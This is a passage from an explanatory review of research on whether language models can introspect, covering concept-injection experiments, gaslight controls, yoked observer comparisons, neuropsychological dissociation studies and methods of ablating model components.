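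That result is weaker than it looks, because an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions is hard to learn from a few hundred examples, even for a learner that can read the hidden states. The fairest benchmark would be a classifier with full access to the hidden states and the same number of examples. If that classifier also failed, we could infer little from the drop in accuracy about what the model can access. Singh and colleagues did repeat the test with more sentences, as a reviewer suggested, using a Qwen model that accepts longer prompts, and accuracy dropped again.

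Their other control doesn't have this problem. They trained a linear classifier on the average of each sentence's token vectors before the first block, which contains information about the words in the sentence but nothing the model has computed from them. The classifier predicted the labels derived from the first principal component at least as well as the model did, so success at the task doesn't require access to later activations.

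They found the same flaw in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by asserting that the capital of France is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon's team measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" were present across the model's layers, sorted each measurement into one of three levels, and asked the model to predict the level from examples.

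| Model | Whose strength | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | known answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | contradicting answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | known answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | contradicting answer | 42% | 50% |

The classifier received only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that the prompt contained an error. Singh and colleagues suspect that it relied on how common the names are. The comparison favours the classifier, which learned from 450 examples, while the models had 30. It shows only that the models could have relied on the names, but this is enough to undermine the claim of privileged access. Singh and colleagues add that a better version of either task might still meet the first condition.

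### An injected thought or an obsessive prompt

In Lindsey's original injection experiment, every trial was either normal or had an injection, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A model could succeed by tracking either. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which they call gaslighting, where they left the activations alone and began the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with sushi."

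They first limited models to the two answers that Lindsey's models could give, that a thought had been injected or that none had. The table shows how often three models claimed an injected thought.

| Model | Normal trials | Injection trials | Gaslight trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma detected some injected thoughts and raised no false alarms, so it would have passed Lindsey's test. But it claimed an injected thought more than four times as often in "gaslight" trials, where the prompt merely told it to be obsessed with something, as it did after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also reproduced Lindsey's pattern and called gaslight trials injections. However, the models had no better answer available, since a prompt that insists on sushi does, in a loose sense,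 put a thought about sushi into the model.

Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with three answers: nothing happened, the researcher injected a thought, or the researcher manipulated the prompt. These are the results with a conversational form of the question:

| Model | Trial | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | normal | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
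| Llama-3.1-70B | injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | gaslight | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | normal | 43.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | injection | 39.6% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | gaslight | 32.2% | 30.1% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | normal | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | injection | 91.2% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | gaslight | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

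No model that reproduced Lindsey's result could reliably tell an injected thought from a change to the prompt. On injection trials, Llama-3.1-70B was almost as likely to attribute the oddity to the prompt as to an injection. When the question was worded more plainly, it scored near chance and answered "injected thought" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed to distinguish the two interventions.

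The larger Llama's answers did differ somewhat between the two kinds of manipulation. When it reported a manipulation of either kind, it called it an injection 52% of the time on injection trials, 38% on gaslight trials and 34% on normal ones. This could reflect a faint ability to recognise the source, or a rule such as "call it an injection if it seems strong". The injections were more noticeable, since the model reported some manipulation on 78% of injection trials but only 45% of gaslight trials. A researcher could adjust the strength of the injection until the model reported manipulation equally often on both kinds of trial, and then see whether the difference in its answers remained.

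Another weakness of the gaslight trials is that the manipulation is in plain text, so anyone who reads the prompt can identify it without access to activations. Llama-3.1-70B still answered "nothing" on 55% of these trials. It either misunderstood the question or failed to apply it to the text, which suggests that its errors were unrelated to introspection. They are therefore poor evidence about what the model can tell from its own activations.

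### Whether confusing two causes shows a lack of access

Someone can hear a faint ringing without being able to tell whether it comes from a phone in the next room or from their own ears. Similarly, a model might detect that the concept of sushi is unusually prominent in its activations without being able to identify the cause. A prompt that repeatedly mentions sushi and an injected vector would both make the concept prominent, so a model that monitored only the content of its states could not tell the two causes apart.

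Singh and colleagues accept this point in a footnote to the August 2026 revision of their paper, where they write that a genuine monitor could represent the content of its states but not their origin. A model could also learn some signature of injected vectors and name the source correctly without any second-order monitoring. A model could therefore pass the three-way test without meeting the second condition, or fail it and still be capable of introspection. The test measures only whether a model's reports single out interventions on its activations, and in these open models they did not.

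Anomaly detection and privileged access are also compatible, although the debate often treats them as rivals. An injection leaves the prompt unchanged, so if a model notices that something is odd, the information must have come from its activations. Its report then meets the first condition, even if the model can't say what is odd or why. The same is true of random noise. Fornasiere and colleagues ruled out one cue by showing that models weren't simply choosing the less probable sentence, but the models may still have been responding to unusual activations in general. Anomaly detection leaves open whether a report meets the second condition.

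Claude models may do better at identifying sources. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that they had some ability to distinguish earlier internal representations from the text they had read. But the experiment didn't require them to decide whether an injection or a manipulated prompt explained something odd, so the result isn't a direct answer to Singh and colleagues.

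### Detecting an injection but guessing "apple"

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ask whether a model that detects an injection can also identify the injected concept. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

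| Model | Detection, worst to best layer | Correct concept, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

The much smaller test on Llama 3.1 405B had had no successes. The rates in the table exclude garbled and off-topic replies. Lederman and Mahowald kept some settings as long as at least 5% of replies were coherent, so some rates may describe only a small minority of trials.

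Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% (3,542) were "apple", and the next most common was "dog", at 6.0%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong answers were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If a model had partial information about the injected concept, its wrong answers should be related to that concept, as "cake" is to "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation and conclude that the detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects an anomaly and then makes up its content.

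"Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word. It gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "name a word". But when it was asked the injection question without an injection, the probability of "apple" never exceeded 0.014% at any layer, so the question alone doesn't make "apple" likely.

The wrong guesses are incomplete evidence because they come only from trials where the model failed to name the concept. Suppose a model gets information about the concept on some trials but not on others, where it defaults to "apple". Its wrong guesses would still be unrelated to the injected concepts, even though its correct answers came from real information. At its best layer, Llama named the correct concept on about 41% of the trials where it detected an injection, far more often than if it had guessed among all the words it knows. Information about the concept therefore reached its answer,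 but the success rate doesn't show how.

Lederman and Mahowald think that the model names the concept correctly because the vector stays on while it writes and steers the text towards the concept. When they turned the vector off at the end of the prompt, Qwen's mentions of the concept dropped sharply but its detection rate did not. Correct names also came later in a reply than wrong ones, which would fit a vector that takes time to steer the text. Macar and colleagues had already found that detection and naming work best at different depths, which also suggests that they rely on separate mechanisms.

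In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Llama's rates rose by up to 9.3 and 7.8 points. They take the larger effect on naming as further evidence that detection and naming are separate. This is not very strong evidence, since the answer was now in the prompt and the model could simply repeat it. There were still no false alarms, which is more telling. A strange word in its own text did not by itself lead either model to claim an injection, whereas Singh and colleagues' obsessive prompts had led other models to do so.

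Lederman and Mahowald also included control questions closer to the injection question than "Is the Earth flat?" Under injection, Qwen sometimes agreed that a researcher had injected another model, and at many layers it did so as often as it reported being injected itself. They interpreted this control differently in an earlier version of the paper, and now focus on the layers where the two rates differ. Even at those layers, with one strong injection, Qwen reported on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

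These rates are lower than those for the injection question, so Lederman and Mahowald regard the detection as real. But it is much weaker than the absence of false alarms suggests. At the layer in question, Qwen claimed to detect a thought on 53.9% of trials, averaged over injection strengths. It gave no false alarms in 30 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 10%, which would make d' at least 1.4. If the 29% rate for the question about hands better reflects how often Qwen says yes without good reason under injection, d' is only about 0.65. This comparison is rough because the figures come from slightly different settings.

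### Evidence that models can identify the concept

Kulveit and colleagues reach a different conclusion about content, based on the test in which their Qwen model picked the injected concept from a list of nine with the steering off. According to the November 2026 version of their paper, giving the model accurate information about how a model might introspect raised the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If errors were spread evenly over the other eight concepts, accuracy would have risen from about 48% to 61%, where chance is 11%. They say this result rules out generic noise as an explanation.

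The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A model can choose a concept from a list more easily than it can name one unprompted, because a faint trace of the concept can determine which of nine options it picks while being too weak to overcome its habit of saying "apple". Fornasiere and colleagues saw a similar difference in models that could pick the noisy sentence out of two but rarely said that a single sentence was noisy. Content can evidently influence a choice made after the steering has stopped.

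Lederman and Mahowald object that this influence need not come from recognition, since the steering itself may have made the concept more probable. An experimenter could test this by asking the model to choose one of the nine words for an unrelated purpose, such as writing a story. If the model picked the injected concept just as often, its answers to the injection question would show a general bias toward that concept.

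### Comparing a model with an outside observer

Researchers can test for privileged access with a yoked comparison, in which a second model gets the same material as the first on every trial and tries to predict the same facts.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They trained one model to predict properties of its own answers, and a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers more accurately than the second did, but it had trouble predicting them on tasks that involve long outputs, such as writing a story.

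Singh and colleagues think this result meets the first condition but not the second, because the model could be simulating itself. If asked whether its answer to a geography question would begin with a vowel, the model could work out the answer, "Everest", and look at the first letter. The second model might have answered "K2". The first model has an advantage because the question is about its own answer, but it doesn't need to represent anything about its own processing.

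The same objection applies to *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), which introduces a set of tests called Introspect-Bench. The paper finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to give particular outputs. But it defines introspection as reasoning about one's own policy, so a model may pass by simulating itself. It also reports that performance doesn't readily transfer between models or tasks.

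For a perturbation experiment, the best outside observer is an intact copy of the same model. It has the same knowledge and habits, reads the same prompt and the same visible answer, and lacks only the noise. Suppose the noised model can tell whether noise was present with a d' of 1.5, and the copy can tell from the transcript with a d' of 1.2. Most of the information was then visible in the text. If the noised model uses the text as well as the copy does and also has independent internal evidence, the sensitivity due to the internal evidence alone is

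√(1.5² − 1.2²) = 0.9

The assumption matters because noise may make a model worse at reading its own transcript. If so, the internal evidence must be stronger than 0.9 to make up for it. For the same reason, if a copy does equally well, the reports alone can't demonstrate that the noised model has internal evidence, though it may still have it.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard than a comparison with one other model. They count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues' input-only classifiers are good examples of a third party that does just as well with little computation.

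How strict this test is depends on what the third party may look at. An observer who sees only the text cannot detect a randomly timed injection, so any model that detects it will pass. An observer with access to the activations can train a linear probe, which takes almost no compute to run, and Ferrara's probes detected changes that the models did not report. If we allow such an observer, hardly any of the detection results in open models would count as introspection, however much the reports depended on the internal state. For self-knowledge, the comparison with the observer who sees only the text seems more relevant, since a better brain scanner wouldn't make people's self-knowledge less direct.

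Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a more permissive definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process connects it to the state it describes. Suppose a model writes a wild story and concludes that its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high. This may meet their definition, because the temperature affected the story and the story affected the conclusion. But anyone else who read the story could draw the same conclusion. Song and colleagues asked models about their temperature and found that the models could appear to introspect in the permissive sense while failing the stricter standard.

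The permissive account requires little more than an accurate state-dependent report. Song and colleagues require privileged access, and Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and second-order monitoring. Much of the disagreement over whether models "can introspect" comes from these differences in definition, and the same experimental result can satisfy one definition and fail another.

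### Training a model to detect changes

Models can learn to detect injections very well. Rivera and Africa, cited by Singh and colleagues, trained a Qwen2.5-32B model to do this, and it detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Ferrara's training had a similar effect on a smaller model. So the activations contain information about the injection, and a model can learn to use it in its reports.

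Results from trained detectors are weak evidence about what an ordinary model does. Training may install a simple threshold rule that wouldn't count as monitoring. Singh and colleagues exclude trained detectors from their experiments for this reason. A trained detector would be more interesting if its ability carried over to tasks it wasn't trained on. The evidence from *Looking Inward* is discouraging, because models that had learned to predict their own behaviour did no better on related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

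The most careful positive result that Singh and colleagues discuss comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each with randomly drawn preferences. One person might care much more about a flat's ceiling height than its price. The models learned these preferences only from examples of choices. In a separate conversation, they had to state how much weight each attribute carried.

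The models' statements correlated with the weights that drove their choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Ordinary versions of the two models couldn't guess the weights (the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01), so the answers didn't come from common sense. Training the models to report accurately on themselves raised the correlations to about 0.75 in new domains. It also raised them for preferences that the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

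This is better evidence of transfer than detecting injections, but it concerns lasting dispositions. Training on a person's choices might also have stored a fact such as "this person wants high ceilings", which the model could later recall without observing any decision. Noise added to a single run leaves no such fact to recall, so random perturbations are a better test of whether a model has access to its current state.

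### Trained denials and Shiller's replications

Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings. Asking a model whether it detects an injected "thought" in its "mind" tends to trigger this denial, whatever its activations contain. Such denials lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the lower false-alarm rate makes the few remaining reports look more trustworthy than they are.

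Lederman and Mahowald found signs of a suppressed "yes" on trials where Qwen and Llama answered that they detected nothing. They used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and it fell again near the last layer. On simple questions whose answer is no, injection lowered the ratio instead. This is evidence against injection generally pushing these two models towards "yes", and against it merely shrinking every preference towards zero.

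The more specific possibility that injection weakens a trained denial remains open. Most models learn to deny having hands as well as having thoughts, and Qwen falsely claimed to feel its hands under injection, as one would expect if injection weakened such denials in general. If so, training a model to deny less would produce more reports of injected thoughts, but some of the increase would not come from detecting them.

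Shiller, writing in December 2026 for Eleos AI Research, reran the injection experiments on many kinds of models and examined how correct answers relate to these denials. Shiller also tested how much of the evidence other factors could explain, and concludes that these factors generally undermine the case for introspection. Shiller thus agrees with Singh and colleagues about open models, but also thinks that no definite conclusions can be drawn.

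Shiller starts from the view that current training is unlikely to produce introspection. A reader who found introspection more plausible to begin with could look at the same mixed results and be less sceptical. The most promising candidates are the leading companies' own models, but outsiders can't inject anything into their activations, so Singh and colleagues could not repeat Lindsey's experiment on Claude. Shiller argues that researchers inside the companies now have to show that their models differ from the open ones, and gaslight trials would be a simple control for them to add.

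## What removing a component can show

Suppose a researcher ablates (removes) one attention head, and the model's answers stay as accurate as before but its confidence no longer predicts its errors. The head might monitor the model's answers, but other explanations are possible. Neuropsychologists, who infer what parts of the brain do from the effects of damage, have debated this kind of inference for decades.

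### Single and double dissociations

When damage impairs one ability and spares another, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. It may mean that only the impaired ability depends on the damaged part. But both abilities may depend on it, and the impaired one may be harder or have a more sensitive test.

Suppose one component supplies the signal for two tasks, and damaging the component weakens this signal by 30%. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, so the share of correct responses is Φ(signal).

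| Task | Signal before | Correct before | Signal after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0 | 99.9% | 2.1 | 98.2% |
| Hard | 1.0 | 84.1% | 0.7 | 75.8% |

With 200 trials per task before the damage and 200 after, a drop of 8.3 points is barely statistically significant, and a drop of 1.7 points isn't significant. The researcher would probably conclude that the component serves only the hard task.

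In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs the hard task and spares the easy one, while a second lesion does the reverse. This rules out the explanation that one task just needs more of a single shared resource. According to *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, the conventional view treats double dissociations as almost irrefutable evidence that the mind has separate modules.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, gave a counterexample using an artificial neural network. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the network learned to map the spellings of concrete and abstract words to their meanings. Its feed-forward connections passed activity onward, and its recurrent connections fed activity back so that the network could settle on a meaning. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so the network used the recurrent connections more effectively for them and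 relied less on the feed-forward ones. Lesions to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired its performance on abstract words, and lesions to the recurrent connections mainly impaired its performance on concrete words. By the usual reasoning, each kind of word would have its own module, but the network had no such modules.

The lesions did show that the two kinds of word relied on the connections to different degrees. Ablations in a language model could likewise show that answers and confidence depend on different parts to different degrees, without showing that any part is a dedicated monitor.

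Double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism that appeared to show them, and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 ablations that on average harm answers and confidence equally, and the difference between the two effects follows a bell curve. About 23 ablations will harm confidence more than answers by over two standard deviations, and about 23 will do the reverse. If the researcher reports only the clearest case of each kind, the result will be a double dissociation. The risk is greater with language models than with patients, because a researcher can ablate thousands of components in an afternoon.

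Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation is not a generally reliable way to reveal the structure of a mind. Researchers have to judge each case on its merits, alongside other evidence.

### Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex

In 2010, Rounis and colleagues reported a single dissociation in healthy people. A square and a diamond appeared for 33 milliseconds on either side of the centre of a screen, followed by a metacontrast mask. Twenty people said which shape was on which side and whether they had seen the shapes more or less clearly than in other trials. The researchers adjusted the contrast throughout to keep accuracy near 75%.

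They then applied rapid bursts of weak magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, for 20 seconds on each side. This kind of stimulation is thought to suppress activity for up to 20 minutes. Accuracy stayed the same, but meta-d' − d' fell by about 0.4 relative to a sham procedure, so people's ratings had become a poorer guide to whether they were right.

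Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, tried to replicate this with 90 volunteers in five groups. They replaced the sham with real stimulation to the top of the head, because prefrontal stimulation can make the face twitch, and people who notice the twitching may expect to do worse. They also asked people whether they were guessing or had some confidence, rather than how clearly they had seen the shapes.

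After exclusions, the prefrontal and control groups had 12 people each. The change in meta-d' − d' differed between the groups by only 0.06, in the opposite direction from an impairment. In a second experiment, 17 of 27 volunteers provided usable data. After prefrontal stimulation, three got worse by at least the average amount in the original study, four improved by at least that much, and ten changed less. The three who got worse also changed markedly after control stimulation, so nobody showed the expected pattern.

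The dispute that followed was mainly about the exclusions. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone whose hit rate or false-alarm rate was below 5% or above 95%, for either the shape judgment or the confidence rating. Near those extremes, a few unusual responses can change meta-d' a great deal, because a rise from 95% to 99% adds 0.68 to z, while a rise from 50% to 54% adds only 0.10. The rule excluded 27 of the 90 volunteers in the first experiment and would have excluded 13 of the 20 people in the original study.

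When they put the excluded people back in the analysis, the difference between the prefrontal and control groups became significant (one-sided p = 0.037). They regard this as an artefact, partly because the control group improved more (0.45) than the prefrontal group declined (0.29).

Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) disagreed in *On a failed attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*. Maniscalco had also worked on the original study. The three simulated the first replication experiment thousands of times, with and without a true effect of the original size. The exclusions barely changed the false positive rate, which was 4.6% without them and 4.8% with them, but they raised statistical power, the chance of detecting a true effect, from 30% to 41%.

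They then considered the pattern in the real data, a significant effect that disappears after exclusions. It occurred in 8.9% of simulations with a true effect and in 2.9% of those without one. If someone begins by thinking a true effect is as likely as not, the probability after seeing this pattern is

0.089 / (0.089 + 0.029) = 75%

One weakness of the calculation is that its simulations used a test equivalent to a two-sided one, and the two-sided p-value for the real data is about 0.074. By that test, the replication's effect was not significant even before the exclusions. The calculation also leaves out the second experiment and the size of the difference that remained after the exclusions.

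In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argue that false positives are a secondary issue, and that scores that no longer measure metacognition should be excluded regardless of the effect on error rates. They also calculated meta-d' in two other ways, with all participants included, and found no effect (p = 0.66 and 0.65).

The replication's statistics support the opposite conclusion from Ruby and colleagues' calculation. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Across both experiments it was 0.34, so the data were about three times as probable if stimulation had no effect as if it had the original effect. Someone who started at even odds would end up giving the original effect a 25% probability instead of 75%.

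Both teams agree the studies were too small. Ruby and colleagues put the original experiment's power at 31%, so it would usually have missed a true effect of the reported size.

A third laboratory got a mixed result. Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, analysed 21 people who each received prefrontal, parietal and control stimulation in different weeks. On the original shape task, prefrontal stimulation didn't reduce metacognitive efficiency, and the data were about eight times as probable without a reduction as with one. On a new task with illusory shapes, there was weak evidence that it did, with a Bayes factor of 1.96 after the researchers removed one outlier. Martin and colleagues think it more plausible that this kind of stimulation doesn't disrupt metacognitive awareness, though they don't rule out an effect. *Perceptual metacognition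 of human faces* reports that the lateral prefrontal cortex supports people's judgments about their own perception of faces, so the kind of stimulus may matter.

Low power is easier to avoid with a language model, because a researcher can ask it thousands of questions. But if a model gives high confidence ratings to 99% of its answers, its meta-d' will still be unstable, and an ablation could appear to change its self-knowledge by altering a handful of ratings. A confidence scale with more than two levels helps, and researchers should choose any exclusion rule before they see the results.

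### Patients with prefrontal damage

Lasting damage has produced a larger effect than magnetic stimulation. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues tested seven patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, eleven with damage to the temporal lobe and nineteen healthy people (*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, 2014). In the perception task, people said which of two circles contained more dots. In the memory task, they studied 50 words and then picked out the studied word in a series of pairs. They completed 200 trials of each task and rated their confidence after every answer.

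| Measure | Prefrontal patients | Temporal lobe patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, perception | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average confidence, perception (1 to 6) | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Metacognitive efficiency, perception | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Metacognitive efficiency, memory | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were as accurate and as confident as everyone else, but their confidence predicted much less well whether they were right about the dots. The difference was clear from healthy people (p = 0.001) but borderline from the temporal lobe patients (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another). In the memory task, the prefrontal patients' metacognitive efficiency was normal.

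This is a single dissociation between two kinds of self-judgment, so, as Fleming and colleagues acknowledge, the same damaged system could serve both if judging one's own perception is more demanding than judging one's own memory. They think this unlikely, because both tasks required the same kind of choice and rating. They also mention that the patients had lived with the damage for at least six months, so their brains might have reorganised and restored metacognition for memory.

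The results don't show what the damaged region does. Bang and colleagues' formula for the M-ratio roughly equates an efficiency of 0.88 with confidence noise about half as large as the sensory noise, and an efficiency of 0.46 with confidence noise nearly twice as large. The extra noise might mean the patients had lost some representation of how reliable their decisions were. But Fleming and colleagues also suggest that the region may keep people's criteria for confidence stable. If a patient's standard for a rating of 5 drifts during the session, their ratings will match their accuracy less well even if they have the same evidence as before.

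### Changing confidence without changing a monitor

Disrupting a brain region not regarded as a monitor can also alter confidence. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (2015), Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. When they targeted the movement for the response a person had not chosen, confidence in correct answers fell and metacognitive performance got worse, but visual discrimination stayed the same. They conclude that the motor system contributes to confidence. Ablating a model component might likewise affect only the step that produces a confidence rating.

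Confidence can also change because the evidence has changed. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) trained two monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. On some trials, as in Zylberberg and colleagues' experiment, a monkey could take a sure bet instead. On half the trials, the researchers passed a weak electric current into a part of the visual cortex where neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to the same direction of motion.

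On stimulated trials, the monkeys took the sure bet less often when the dots moved in the direction the stimulated neurons preferred, and more often when the dots moved the opposite way. Their judgments of direction shifted too, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.87 across the 63 stimulation sites. Adding real motion to the display had much the same effect. Stimulation did not make the monkeys take the sure bet more often overall, as it might have if they had noticed that something was wrong.

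The observer from the earlier dot example, whose cut-off for high confidence is 1.5, shows why choices and confidence move together. Suppose stimulation adds 0.5 to the evidence on every trial:

| Motion | Average evidence | Accuracy | High-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward | 1 → 1.5 | 84% → 93% | 31% → 50% |
| Leftward | −1 → −0.5 | 84% → 69% | 31% → 18% |

Confidence changes a lot in both rows, even though the rule that turns evidence into confidence stays the same. A researcher who looked only at leftward trials might think that stimulation had damaged the observer's ability to judge their own answers, or that the observer had noticed the stimulation.

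Fetsch and colleagues tested this account with a mathematical model of the decision. They kept the rule for confidence fixed and used the monkeys' opt-outs to estimate how much the stimulation had changed the evidence. The model then predicted the monkeys' judgments of direction well. The researchers interpret this to mean that "the brain does not know that it is being stimulated."

Stimulation differed slightly from real motion because it also made the evidence slightly noisier. In a control experiment at eight sites, a current ten times as strong activated neurons with many different preferences. The monkeys became worse at the task and opted out on 49% of trials instead of 45%. They could therefore express lower confidence overall, so a limit of the method alone doesn't explain why the weak current did not make them opt out more often.

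Researchers could run a similar test on a language model by first measuring, in the intact model, how stated confidence depends on the logit gap between the chosen answer and its closest alternative. They would then ablate a component and check whether the same relation predicts the new confidence. If it does, a change in the evidence is enough to explain the result. If confidence changes more than the relation predicts, the ablation may have affected a later step or removed evidence that the logit gap doesn't capture.

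Another useful test is to have the model rate someone else's answers. Removing a component that helps to write ratings should disrupt the ratings of all answers. If the component carries information only about the model's own answers, removing it should not change the model's ratings of other answers. That result would still not show second-order monitoring.

### Four ways to ablate a component

A researcher can't simply take a component out of a language model, because later layers still need some input in its place. Something has to replace the missing output, and the choice can change the result. There are four common methods:

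- Zero ablation: replace the output with zeros.
- Mean ablation: replace it with the component's average output over many texts.
- Resample ablation: replace it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen text.
- Optimal ablation: replace it with the constant that does the least harm to the model's performance.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method. If L(a) is the model's average loss when the component always outputs a, and L₀ is the loss of the intact model, the component's importance is

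Δ = min L(a) − L₀

where the minimum is over all possible values of a. Zeros and the mean are constants too, so they can never give a smaller Δ than the optimal constant. Nor can resampling, because its average loss is an average of L(a) over many values of a.

The methods can give different results because ablation deletes the information in the component's output, and the replacement may also insert misleading information. For example, suppose a component outputs 6 for questions on familiar subjects and 4 for questions on unfamiliar ones. A later layer subtracts 5 and multiplies the result by 3 to get the logit for "confident" minus the logit for "unsure". Half the questions are on familiar subjects, and the model should say "confident" only for those. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct report.

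| Component's output | "Confident", familiar | "Confident", unfamiliar | Loss | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (6 or 4) | 95% | 5% | 0.05 | – |
| Mean (5) | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Resampled (6 or 4 at random) | 50% on average | 50% on average | 1.55 | 1.50 |
| Zero | almost 0% | almost 0% | 7.50 | 7.45 |

All three replacements delete the same information, because the output no longer depends on the question. Yet the component seems more than eleven times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation. An output of 0 signals an extremely unfamiliar subject to the later layer, so the model outputs "unsure" every time. A researcher might report that the model had lost its confidence, when the ablation had given it a false signal. Resampling keeps each output within the normal range, but the signal is wrong half the time.

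In this example, the mean, 5, is also the optimal constant, so deleting the information has an effect of 0.64, and any effect above that comes from giving the later layer a misleading value. With real components, the mean and the optimal constant can differ. The mean may also be a value the component never outputs in normal use, as 5 is here, and a more complicated later layer might respond to it unpredictably.

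Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is, in a certain sense, the standard choice for measuring a component's importance. They also used it to find circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. These circuits were smaller and had lower loss than those found with earlier methods.

However, the best constant depends on the loss. A constant that does the least harm to the model's answers may still distort its confidence reports, so researchers need to specify which behaviour they want to preserve. A low Δ can also mean that the task has a good default answer. If a model is right 95% of the time, a constant that makes it always say "confident" may barely raise the average loss, but measuring type 2 sensitivity would show that the model's reports no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

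### When later layers compensate

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Suppose the logit for "confident" is normally 3.0 above the logit for "unsure", and one component contributes 2.0 of this difference. When a researcher removes the component, later layers receive a different input and happen to restore 1.4, so the difference falls by only 0.6.

| Condition | Logit difference | Chance of "confident" |
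|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3.0 | 95% |
| Component removed, later layers held fixed | 1.0 | 73% |
| Component removed, later layers free to respond | 2.4 | 92% |

The measured effect is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6, so 70% of the component's contribution is hidden. To uncover it, the researcher can record the outputs of the later layers in the intact model and hold them at those values during the ablation. The difference then falls by the full 2.0. The 2.0 measures the component's direct contribution to the intact model's output, and the 0.6 measures how much the output falls when the component is removed and the later layers can adjust.

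Later layers can offset the effect of an ablation without containing anything that detects or repairs damage. For example, a later layer might normally reduce confidence in proportion to how high it already is. When the ablation lowers confidence, this layer reduces it less, which looks like repair. Two components might also carry the same information, so removing either one has no effect but removing both has a large one. Researchers who ablate only one component at a time would miss this.

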